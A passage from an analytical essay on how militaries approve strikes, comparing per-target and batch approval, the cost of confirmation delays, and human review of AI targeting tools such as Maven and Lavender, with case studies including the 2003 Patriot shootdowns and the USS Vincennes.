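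In a spoken conversation, a controller may hear doubt in a pilot's voice as well as the numbers, and other people on the channel may hear a mistake. But the Kunduz crew voiced its doubts repeatedly and still fired, so keeping the conversation is not enough by itself.

Data links help most when they carry information back from the aircraft. If the controller's tablet showed where the aircraft's sensor was pointing, a 400-metre error would be obvious on the map. This depends on the link working, and Campbell said that the gunship over Kunduz could no longer send video or electronic messages. Crews therefore need to practise checking by voice that the sensor is pointing at the intended target.

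### Making the two parties compare what they know

Two-party clearance works when the parties have different information and compare it. The Kunduz crew and controller had different information but never compared the parts that conflicted. The B-1B crew and controller did compare their information, but they relied on a test that could not distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones.

A procedure can improve the comparison by requiring each party to report what it observes before hearing what the other expects. The crew would give the coordinates of its aim point from its own sensor and describe what is there. The controller would give the latest position of every friendly group, with the time of each report, and account for anyone who had moved. A report that "all friendlies are within 100 metres of the landing zones" is of little use half an hour later if a team has since climbed a hill.

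Both should also say how they know what they report. "I can see the target" and "an Afghan officer described the target to me" may lead to the same clearance, but the crew should look for another source after hearing the second. Before anyone treats "no strobes" as evidence of an enemy, someone also has to confirm that the sensor can detect a strobe at that range, ideally by pointing it at a friendly position where someone is already wearing one.

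Finally, the procedure needs a rule for doubt that persists. If the crew has asked for confirmation twice and received the same description each time, a third request will probably add nothing. The crew should hold fire until someone supplies new evidence, such as matching coordinates or a report from a person who can see the building. When troops are in immediate danger, holding fire may lead to deaths, and the commander may have to accept the doubt. The commander should make that decision explicitly, knowing that nobody has confirmed the target.

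## Approving targets one by one or in batches

In batch approval, one decision covers several attacks. A ground controller who says "cleared to engage" gives this kind of approval, and commanders can approve much larger batches, such as a list of hundreds of targets or every radar in a valley. In per-engagement approval, someone makes a separate decision for each attack. Batch approval saves time, but the approver usually knows less about each target, and more can change before the weapons arrive.

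### What one decision can cover

| One decision covers | What the approver can know | What may change before impact |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon | What the target looks like now, if a sensor is watching it | Whatever happens while the weapon is in flight |
| One target | The evidence on that target and the weapons planned for it | People may arrive or leave before the attack, or between the first bomb and the second |
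| A list | The file on each target, if the approver reads it; otherwise only totals, categories and an estimated error rate | Any entry can go out of date, and the last attack may come days after the first |
| A class of object, in one area for a set time | No individual target, only the description, the software's record at recognising it and what else is usually in the area | Which objects turn up, including civilian ones that resemble the class |

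Approving each weapon separately helps most when someone can see the target. A cruise missile can take more than an hour to reach a distant building that no sensor is monitoring, so the approver would learn nothing new by deciding on each missile separately.

Signing a list of targets can be a careful decision if each target was examined first. A commander may sign a list of 100 targets after analysts and a lawyer have examined each one, or may sign a similar list that software produced and nobody reviewed. The signature looks the same in the record either way, so a specification should state who must examine each target and when.

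When a human approves a class of object, nobody examines the individual target before the weapon selects it. Automated air defences, the familiar example, complete engagements on their own, but only within narrow limits that a human set in advance, as Summers (2026) notes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Misidentification is less likely with incoming missiles than with military trucks, because few civilian objects fly like a missile but many civilian trucks look like military ones.

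### How an approved list ages

The US military plans its daily air attacks on a 72-hour cycle (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Staff spend about 24 hours developing and ranking targets, then lock the list 36 hours before the day of the attacks begins. Because that day lasts 24 hours, an aircraft may hit a target up to 60 hours after the list was locked.

Planners have often kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack, a unit with an old copy of the target list may still bomb it. A single shared database would remove much of this danger, which is a good argument for using software in targeting.

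Adding a late target is difficult because the change can affect aircraft, refuelling and timing throughout the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit existing targets that had become urgent. Removing a target is much easier, since the crew can keep its bombs. A force can therefore let staff take a doubtful target off the list at any time, even if additions have to wait for the next cycle.

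### Maven and the opening strikes on Iran

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the main US targeting software. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen. According to Hvylya, operators click to approve or reject targets in Target Workbench, where they can also set priorities and send orders directly to weapons systems.

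The Pentagon's public demonstrations show one target at a time. They don't show how long an approver spends on each target in a real campaign, or how often one person approves many targets at once.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Experts put that at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported a slightly lower early military count of 900 on the first day, then 300 on the second and 500 on the third. After the tenth day, the rate settled at 300 to 500 a day.

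CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that the first day's targets came from a list that US Central Command had kept for a long time. The rate of attacks later fell, probably in part because that list ran out and staff needed time to identify new targets, confirm the identification and plan each attack. Aircraft also needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Staff had therefore had the most time to review the targets for the fastest day of the campaign. Maven may have made it much quicker to match those targets to weapons, but that doesn't mean anyone had to approve them in a hurry.

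Official statements about speed don't show how much review took place. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These figures appear to describe different parts of the process, and neither measures how long a person spent judging a target.

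Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). This could be true whether commanders approve targets one by one or in batches, because a commander who approves 500 files without reading them has also made a final decision.

Witnesses raised the same problem on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reported. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster process makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted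 policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular place and whether investigators can audit its decisions afterwards. Auditing a batch approval would require records of the time spent on each target and the evidence the approver opened, which a single timestamp for the whole list does not provide.

Faster targeting could still be more accurate if the software finds evidence that people would miss. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates. Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), found no evidence that early use of the software in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after its introduction, although that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

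### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed allegations about hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Officers did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

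The same officer, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., reported doing dozens of these reviews a day and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check of likely harm to bystanders followed. B. also said that most errors arose because the system identified suspects by their phones, which they might have given to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice could not have caught these errors, however long the check took.

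According to a repost on iSideWith of Abraham's article, the army began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If the sample contained 300 people, the true accuracy was probably between about 87 and 93 percent. The check was therefore a reasonable way to measure the system's accuracy, but it couldn't show which of the other people on the list were errors. Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong names. A single check would also miss errors that arose later, such as when a phone changed hands.

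The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Conversation, it replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. It has also described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

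RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge who is right without access to the military's systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts software gathers the data and a person handles the result. The accounts differ over how much analysis that person did. The military's records could help settle this. If the system was wrong about one person in ten and analysts examined each case independently, they should have rejected a substantial share of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' account.

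### How many reviewers a campaign needs

A force can review every target only if it has enough staff. The table shows the total working time and the number of posts the force would have to staff around the clock.

| Time per target | 1,000 targets in a day | 400 targets in a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours (1 post) | 2.2 hours (1 post) |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours (7 posts) | 67 hours (3 posts) |
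| 1 hour | 1,000 hours (42 posts) | 400 hours (17 posts) |

On eight-hour shifts, seven posts need 21 people and 42 posts need 126. Even 126 people is a small staff for a campaign in which one Tomahawk missile costs about $3.5 million. Maven alone had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), though most of them probably aren't qualified to review targets. A staff shortage is therefore a weak reason for 20-second reviews in a planned campaign.

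The requirement would be higher than the table shows, because staff also have to review targets that they then reject, and a second reviewer doubles the hours. Ten minutes may be enough for an isolated radar but not for a building on a crowded street. But a force with a long-standing list doesn't have to do all the work on the first day. Before the war, four people could review 1,000 targets for ten minutes each in just over five working days, leaving only a short check for changes on the first day.

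More seriously, militaries may use the software to cut the staff who would review the targets. In exercises, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a 2003 team of more than 2,000. If those 20 people worked in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at any time. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would occupy all seven and leave nobody to plan attacks. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports a possible rate of 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, even if all 20 people worked at once and did nothing else, each person could spend only 72 seconds on a target.

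Maven could instead give analysts more time to analyse each target. Drew Cukor, who founded the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an hour of work included less than two minutes of analysis. If software collects the data, an analyst who spends ten minutes on a target does more than five times as much analysis as in that hour.

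Commanders decide whether to use the saved time for review or for more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that judgement requires. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom the House commission listed as a witness, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A force that measures success by the number of targets struck has a strong incentive to use the saved time to strike more.

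### What checking a sample can show

A commander without time to check every target might check some at random. Suppose that 2 of 100 targets are wrong and that a check always reveals a wrong target. If the commander checks 20, the chance that both wrong targets are among the unchecked 80 is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 64 percent.

| Targets checked out of 100 | Chance of finding neither bad target | Chance of finding both |
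|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 64% | 4% |
| 50 | 25% | 25% |
| 80 | 4% | 64% |
| 90 | 1% | 81% |

The reviewer would have to check 78 targets to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two, so it makes sense to check them all.

Sampling works better for judging the process that produced a long list than for finding every wrong target on it. If 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain four of them on average, and will miss them all only about 1 percent of the time. A commander who removes those four and approves the rest will approve the other 16 wrong targets. Staff should instead look for a common cause of the errors, such as an old database, and review every target that shares it.

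Reviewers can improve on random selection by checking the riskiest targets first, such as those with old images or nearby homes. They also need to randomly check some of the targets that look safe, because an outdated file may show no sign of risk.

### The case for judging every target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, contains the main rules on attacks. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the objective turns out not to be military. Article 51 prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified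 the protocol, but lawyers widely regard its basic duties of distinction and precaution as customary law that binds all states.

These articles strongly support individual verification. A low average error rate doesn't show that a particular house is a military objective, and the likely harm depends on who lives near it. A similar moral argument is that the people in that house are owed a judgement about their own case. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh civilian harm as life-and-death decisions that militaries are bringing AI into. Each of these decisions can differ between two targets on the same list.

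Some reasons for refusing a strike have nothing to do with accuracy. Summers explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether forces should carry it out. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn local people against the coalition. An adviser who sees only the totals for a batch can't judge whether a particular strike would have these effects.

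However, the treaty does not require a separate signature for each target. Several people can share the work of verifying an attack, and a commander can rely on them. The meaning of "feasible" also depends on the circumstances. Planners with a long-standing list can plainly spend ten minutes checking each target, but a crew with seconds to act can't do as much. A force that could have waited but chose to strike quickly has a poor excuse for not checking.

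Approving targets one by one can also be a formality, as in the individual reviews that Lavender's critics describe. An approver who faces hundreds of similar prompts a day is likely to become habituated, so a list that experts examined carefully the night before may be safer than 400 hurried individual approvals.

### The case for deciding in advance

*The Hour That Worked*, a commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence think tank RUSI, develops this idea by comparing two US operations against Iran. In June 2025, during Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on two nuclear sites, and a submarine fired missiles at a third. The main strikes took about 25 minutes. Planners had already decided whether to attack, which weapons to use and how many to drop, so the crews made none of these decisions.

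Oktenli contrasts this with the 2026 campaign, in which AI helped forces strike targets at a much higher rate. In Oktenli's view, that speed removed the time in which someone would have checked the outdated data behind the strike on the Minab school. Oktenli proposes a checkpoint before the attack, open to later inspection by others, at which a person validates the data and makes the substantive decision.

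Oktenli accepts the objection that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are much easier targets than a long and changing list, but replies that the school was not hard to identify and that no step required anyone to check the old data. Oktenli also accepts the objection that forces can't script most combat in advance, and asks only that every operation keep some point at which people validate the data.

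The case for an inspection point is more convincing than the comparison. Even if one target in every 1,000 went wrong, an operation against three sites would avoid error 99.7 percent of the time, so one operation without errors is little evidence for its method. It is also doubtful that speed removed the check in Minab. If the school was on Central Command's long-standing list, staff may have had years to recheck it before the war began. Advance planning gives people time to validate a target, but someone still has to require them to validate it and to recheck it when the evidence gets old.

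### The case for watching the system

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when stakes are high and time is short. In his main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They can miss a real threat or kill innocent people, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro believes that commanders should decide beforehand how to balance the two errors and build that balance into the system, since a tired operator can't apply it consistently.

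Under this proposal, operators would have the important job of watching for signs that the whole system was failing, such as unusual outputs or a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each target.

Critics object that combat is too varied for software to learn. Santoro answers that a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive data would probably also be too novel for one person under extreme pressure. Santoro adds that if the clues guiding human judgement are systematic, designers can in principle build them into the model. On accountability, Santoro would extend the military's existing distinctions between honest mistake, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the people who design, buy and deploy the system.

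This is a good argument against asking an operator to repeat the software's work in a few seconds with the same information. It is weaker when the operator has different information. A soldier may know that a white van belongs to a local baker, even if no database records it. The argument also doesn't apply when reviewers have hours to assess a planned attack.

Monitoring alone also reacts to errors only after they happen. If a force makes 400 attacks a day and its error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the number of wrong strikes rises from 8 to 16 a day. A monitor could notice that change within a day or so if the results come in quickly. They often won't, because an image of a destroyed building shows that the bomb hit but not who was inside. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for checking targets beforehand, but a useful addition to it, especially for finding faults that affect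 many targets.

### The coalition red card

In a coalition, one country's approval may not be enough. A "red card" is the right of a contributing nation's commander to refuse to take part in a strike that would break that nation's rules. For example, a British commander could withhold British aircraft from an attack that American rules allow. The coalition might still carry out the attack with another country's aircraft.

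Oktenli points out that a red card works only if the national representative has time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If software shortens the process to seconds, the representative still has the right to refuse but too little time to use it. Oktenli adds that NATO's current standards don't explain how the red card should work at that speed.

Batches could make it easier or harder for a national representative to object. A list that arrives the evening before gives the representative a real opportunity to do so, but reviewing 400 targets at ten minutes each would take 67 hours, so a small national team could not examine them all. The software could sort the list by national contribution and show the team the targets for which its country would provide aircraft, bases or intelligence. The coalition should not treat silence as consent, and the system should keep that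 country's forces out of the attack until the representative agrees. The representative also needs the power to withdraw consent later, because a reason to refuse may appear only after the list has closed.

### Conditions for approving a batch

Batch approval is easiest to defend for fixed military targets far from civilians, such as the radars and runways of an isolated airfield, when someone has examined each one. It is hardest to defend when the targets are people, because they move among civilians and software can easily misidentify them. For cases in between, a specification can limit what a single approval covers.

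An approval should expire after a period that depends on how quickly the target can change. A runway might stay approved for days and a parked truck for minutes. Suppose that each week, one in every 1,000 buildings on a target list turns from military to civilian use. A list of 1,000 would contain one civilian building after a week and about 51 after a year. When an approval expires, the weapon should stay locked until someone renews the approval.

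The evidence needs its own age limit, counted from the newest observation that someone has examined. Renewing a signature should not restart the count.

Some targets should never be approved in a batch. A force might require individual review for people, for buildings near homes, schools or hospitals, and for any target supported by only one source. Software can apply these rules, provided it uses maps and records other than the database that produced the target list.

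Events that cancel a single operator's consent, such as a truck driving off, a phone changing hands or an addition to the no-strike list, should also cancel the target's place in a batch. An error elsewhere in the batch should have the same effect on related targets. If a crew reports that one "barracks" is a clinic, the system should suspend every target from the same source until analysts find out what went wrong.

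Approving a class of object calls for tighter limits, because the approver can't know what will turn up. The area matters as much as the software. Suppose a program recognises every military radar vehicle but mistakes 1 in 100 civilian trucks for a radar vehicle. In a desert with ten radars and five trucks, it will rarely misidentify a truck. In a valley with ten radars and 200 trucks, it will misidentify two trucks on average, so about one in six of its targets will be civilian. A supplier could truthfully call the program 99 percent accurate on trucks in both places.

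The approval should specify the area, the hours and the maximum number of attacks. It should be based on a recent count of civilian objects in the area that resemble the targets. A limit of three attacks before someone examines the results would stop the program from repeating the same error all night. If traffic through the area increases, the approval should lapse, even if the specified hours have not ended.

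## Weighing the delay against its military cost

Every release step takes time, and a delay that makes no difference in one attack can get people killed in another. While an operator waits, an incoming weapon may get through, a mobile target may escape, friendly troops may go without support, an aircrew may stay in danger longer, or an opponent may fire first. A designer should estimate each of these risks separately because they differ greatly.

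### How long engagements take

Air defence leaves the least time for confirmation steps. Ukraine uses mobile fire groups, small teams that drive to a drone's path and shoot it down. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut these teams' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

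Attacks on moving ground targets usually take minutes. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* relays a report from August 2026 that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, has cut the time between detecting and striking a target from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The New York Times' *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* describes an attack in which three drones were in the air within minutes of a duty officer logging a Russian soldier's position.

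Troops who call for air support may wait much longer. In the 2014 B-1B strike, about 33 minutes passed from when the group came under fire until the bomber dropped its bombs. That attack went badly, so it may have taken longer than most. The crew needed four passes of about five minutes each. A short delay can grow into another pass, possibly under fire, if the aircraft flies past its release point while the crew waits for a button to unlock.

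| Cost | Example of the time involved | Share that a five-second wait uses |
|---|---:|---:|
| An incoming weapon gets through | 6 seconds | 83% |
| A mobile target escapes | 3 to 5 minutes | 2 to 3% |
| Friendly troops wait for support | 33 minutes | 0.3% |
| A crew stays exposed | 5 minutes per pass | 2%, or a whole extra pass |
| An opponent fires first | No public measurement | Depends on how closely matched the two sides are |

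The chance of losing a mobile target during a delay depends on how long the target stays exposed. Suppose trucks stay in the open for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. About 0.8 percent of them would leave during a five-second delay. If they stay for two minutes on average, about 4 percent would leave.

Ukraine gained far more by shortening the rest of the process. If target trucks stay in place for ten minutes on average, 86 percent will leave before a force that takes 20 minutes can strike, compared with 33 percent for a force that takes four minutes. Adding five seconds to those four minutes would raise the share that escapes by only about half a percentage point.

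The total waiting time is a poor guide to how many targets would escape, because many crews work in parallel. Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day, according to Averre (2026) in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. A five-second wait before each would have added up to 357 hours over the month, spread across those crews. The hit count also mixes cases that need different rules. It includes shelters, which cannot move, as well as drones shot down in flight, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

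### When a weapon is already on its way

Suppose a radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the defenders. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second it arrives in 28. A five-second delay uses 6 percent of the available time against the slower missile and 18 percent against the faster one.

These percentages understate the delay's effect on the defence, because the defenders can't use all of that time to decide. Suppose they need ten seconds to track and classify the missile, their interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second, and they have to hit the missile at least 5 km away.

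| Missile speed | Time to arrive | Share that five seconds uses | Time left to decide | Share that five seconds uses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 m/s | 83 s | 6% | 52 s | 10% |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | 18% | 7 s | 69% |

The delay uses up most of the decision time available against the faster missile. It may also leave the defenders no time for a second shot if their first one misses.

Drones are slower. Russia's jet-powered Geran-3 flies at 350 to 550 km/h, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*. Even at top speed it takes 164 seconds to cover 25 km, so a battery that detects it at that distance may have time for a careful review. A team that can fire only when the drone is close may have none. The exemption should therefore depend on the time left to decide as well as the type of target.

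When several weapons arrive together, the decisions queue. If 12 targets arrive in a minute, a reviewer who takes 15 seconds per decision can handle four of them. Three reviewers can keep up if the targets arrive evenly. If all 12 appear at once, 28 seconds from impact, each reviewer can finish only one decision in time, so the force would need 12 reviewers.

A five-second minimum does not have to lengthen that queue. If the countdown runs while the reviewer examines the target, a 15-second review still takes 15 seconds. If it starts after the reviewer finishes, each decision takes 20 seconds and the reviewer handles three a minute instead of four. Software can also sort the queue by time to impact. A commander can let one decision cover a group of incoming missiles, but then someone has to make sure the group does not include a friendly aircraft flying home.

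### A break-even rule

A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose staff and software nominate 1,000 targets, of which 2 percent are wrong. Suppose also that the delay leads operators to catch 30 percent of the wrong targets but allows 1 percent of the valid ones to escape.

The delay prevents strikes on six of the 20 wrong targets but causes the loss of 9.8 of the 980 valid ones. If a wrong strike is *H* times as bad as losing a valid target, the delay is worthwhile when 6*H* is greater than 9.8, or when *H* is greater than about 1.6.

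In general, let *w* be the share of targets that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the delay catches, and *v* the share of valid targets that it loses. The delay pays when

*H* > *v*(1 − *w*) / (*cw*).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Wrong targets | Caught by the delay | Valid targets lost | Break-even *H* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 2% | 30% | 1% | 1.6 |
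| Planned attack on a fixed building | 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| Truck that stays exposed for two minutes | 2% | 30% | 4% | 6.5 |
| Fast incoming missile | 2% | 30% | 20% | 33 |
| Starting example, but operators ignore the wait | 2% | 3% | 1% | 16 |

In the planned attack, the delay is justified even if a wrong strike is only a sixth as bad as a lost target. A fixed building will usually still be there an hour later, so losing it may just mean attacking it on the next flight. In missile defence, losing the target means the missile gets through. Shooting down a full airliner is much worse than letting one small drone hit an empty field, but it's hard to argue that it is 33 times as bad as letting a missile hit a crowded ship.

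The last row shows that a wait which operators ignore costs just as many valid targets and prevents few wrong strikes.

These percentages are all invented, and no public study gives real ones for weapons. The rule still helps a military see what to measure and when rough estimates are enough. For the fixed building, the inputs could be wrong by a factor of five and the delay would still be worthwhile, as long as a wrong strike was at least as bad as a lost target. Even when the averages favour attacking, a commander who knows that a target is civilian can't legally attack it.

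### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official British summary. ARI's figure of less than ten seconds is less reliable, because the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Having a minute to decide also weakens ARI's claim that the operator was only a witness.

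Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. It had just begun its descent, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The summary gives no figure for how long this would have taken, so it is unclear whether five seconds would have been enough.

A longer wait would not have fixed the causes of the error. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers radio challenges to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed without its crew knowing. The battery lacked the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known threat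 from Iraq.

The crew's training made them less likely to use extra time well. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Automatic engagement was the Patriot's default mode, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

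On 2 April, US forces shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification, so it is hard to tell what a delay would have changed.

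The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. It found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

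By the Board's count of nine missiles and two aircraft, 2 of 11 engagements were wrong, or 18 percent. Using that share instead of 2 percent lowers the break-even *H* for a fast incoming missile from 33 to about 3. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few engagements. A delay that lost 20 percent of valid targets would also have let about two of the nine missiles through. Even so, a need for speed doesn't by itself settle whether to delay. A force that faces few missiles and many friendly aircraft has more reason to wait than one under heavy attack.

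### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas, and killed about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

The crew took 7 minutes and 5 seconds from first detecting the aircraft to deciding to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

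The main misidentification came early. An operator left an IFF query pointed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away. The query probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the Airbus was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but the crew kept the fighter label for the remaining minutes.

Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. More than a minute passed, and the information reaching Rogers got worse. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own data showed it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet.

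Checking the altitude would have taken seconds. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct figure on the console in front of him but relied on the shouted reports. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. A prompt that made the adviser read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, would have been more useful than another minute of waiting.

Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have determined the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. The investigating officer concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data had been his only source.

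Checking with a second ship could also have helped. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the frigate Sides identified the same aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. Rogers had tactical command of the Sides, so a procedure could have required him to ask for its assessment before firing.

Waiting longer would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been hostile. It was closing at about six nautical miles a minute and was roughly ten miles away when the ship fired. Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

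The two disasters needed different remedies. The Patriot crew needed to wait, because the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have corrected the system's classification without any action from them. On the Vincennes, the correct evidence was already on a console, and waiting gave false reports time to accumulate.

### Whether the slower side loses

These calculations leave out an opponent who is also trying to fire. If one side's weapons act at machine speed while the other side's need a person's confirmation, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. ARI concedes that its five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed.

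Ukraine's experience shows that slow approval can badly weaken air defence. In the Soviet-style system it inherited, radar data went up to a command centre, which sent back an order. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), an opinion article, describes targets that had flown on before permission arrived, and units in early 2022 waiting for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors responded by gathering data wherever they could, including from civilian flight-tracking apps.

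In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine describes a recent exercise in Germany in which a roughly platoon-sized Ukrainian team stopped a US armoured brigade. The brigade had far more firepower but couldn't connect its sensors and weapons as quickly.

The effect of a five-second delay depends on how quickly both sides can fire. Suppose two sides detect each other at the same moment, and each takes between one and three minutes to fire, with every time in that range equally likely. Without a delay, each side fires first half the time. Adding five seconds to one side's time lowers its chance of firing first only to 46 percent. If both sides instead take between 5 and 15 seconds, the same delay lowers the delayed side's chance to about 13 percent. The tempo argument is therefore strong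 for drones fighting other drones and weak for most attacks that take minutes to arrange.

The need to fire first hardly applies to a headquarters or bridge that planners have watched for weeks. Even in a fast campaign, human review may not be the slowest stage. Modern War Institute describes US soldiers reporting a target by voice, sending a screenshot to staff and then typing the coordinates into another system. If each transfer takes two minutes, removing one would offset 24 five-second delays.

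The Ukrainian process in that account still includes a human review. Software takes about 2.2 seconds to detect a probable vehicle in drone video, and then a person classifies it and publishes it to a shared map. Much of the speed comes from everyone working on the same record and from local commanders already having authority to act. The exercise is therefore good evidence that slow handoffs put a force at a disadvantage, but it does little to show that a short consent step would.

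Honcharuk (2026), in *Time Domain*, argues that the decisive speed is how quickly a force turns battlefield experience into new tactics and equipment. Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who now chairs a company that builds autonomous systems, says a unit that updates its methods every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even with fewer people and resources. A delay of a few seconds per engagement hardly affects that cycle. But the argument relies heavily on successful units that Honcharuk knows well, and it doesn't show that a gun crew can safely wait.

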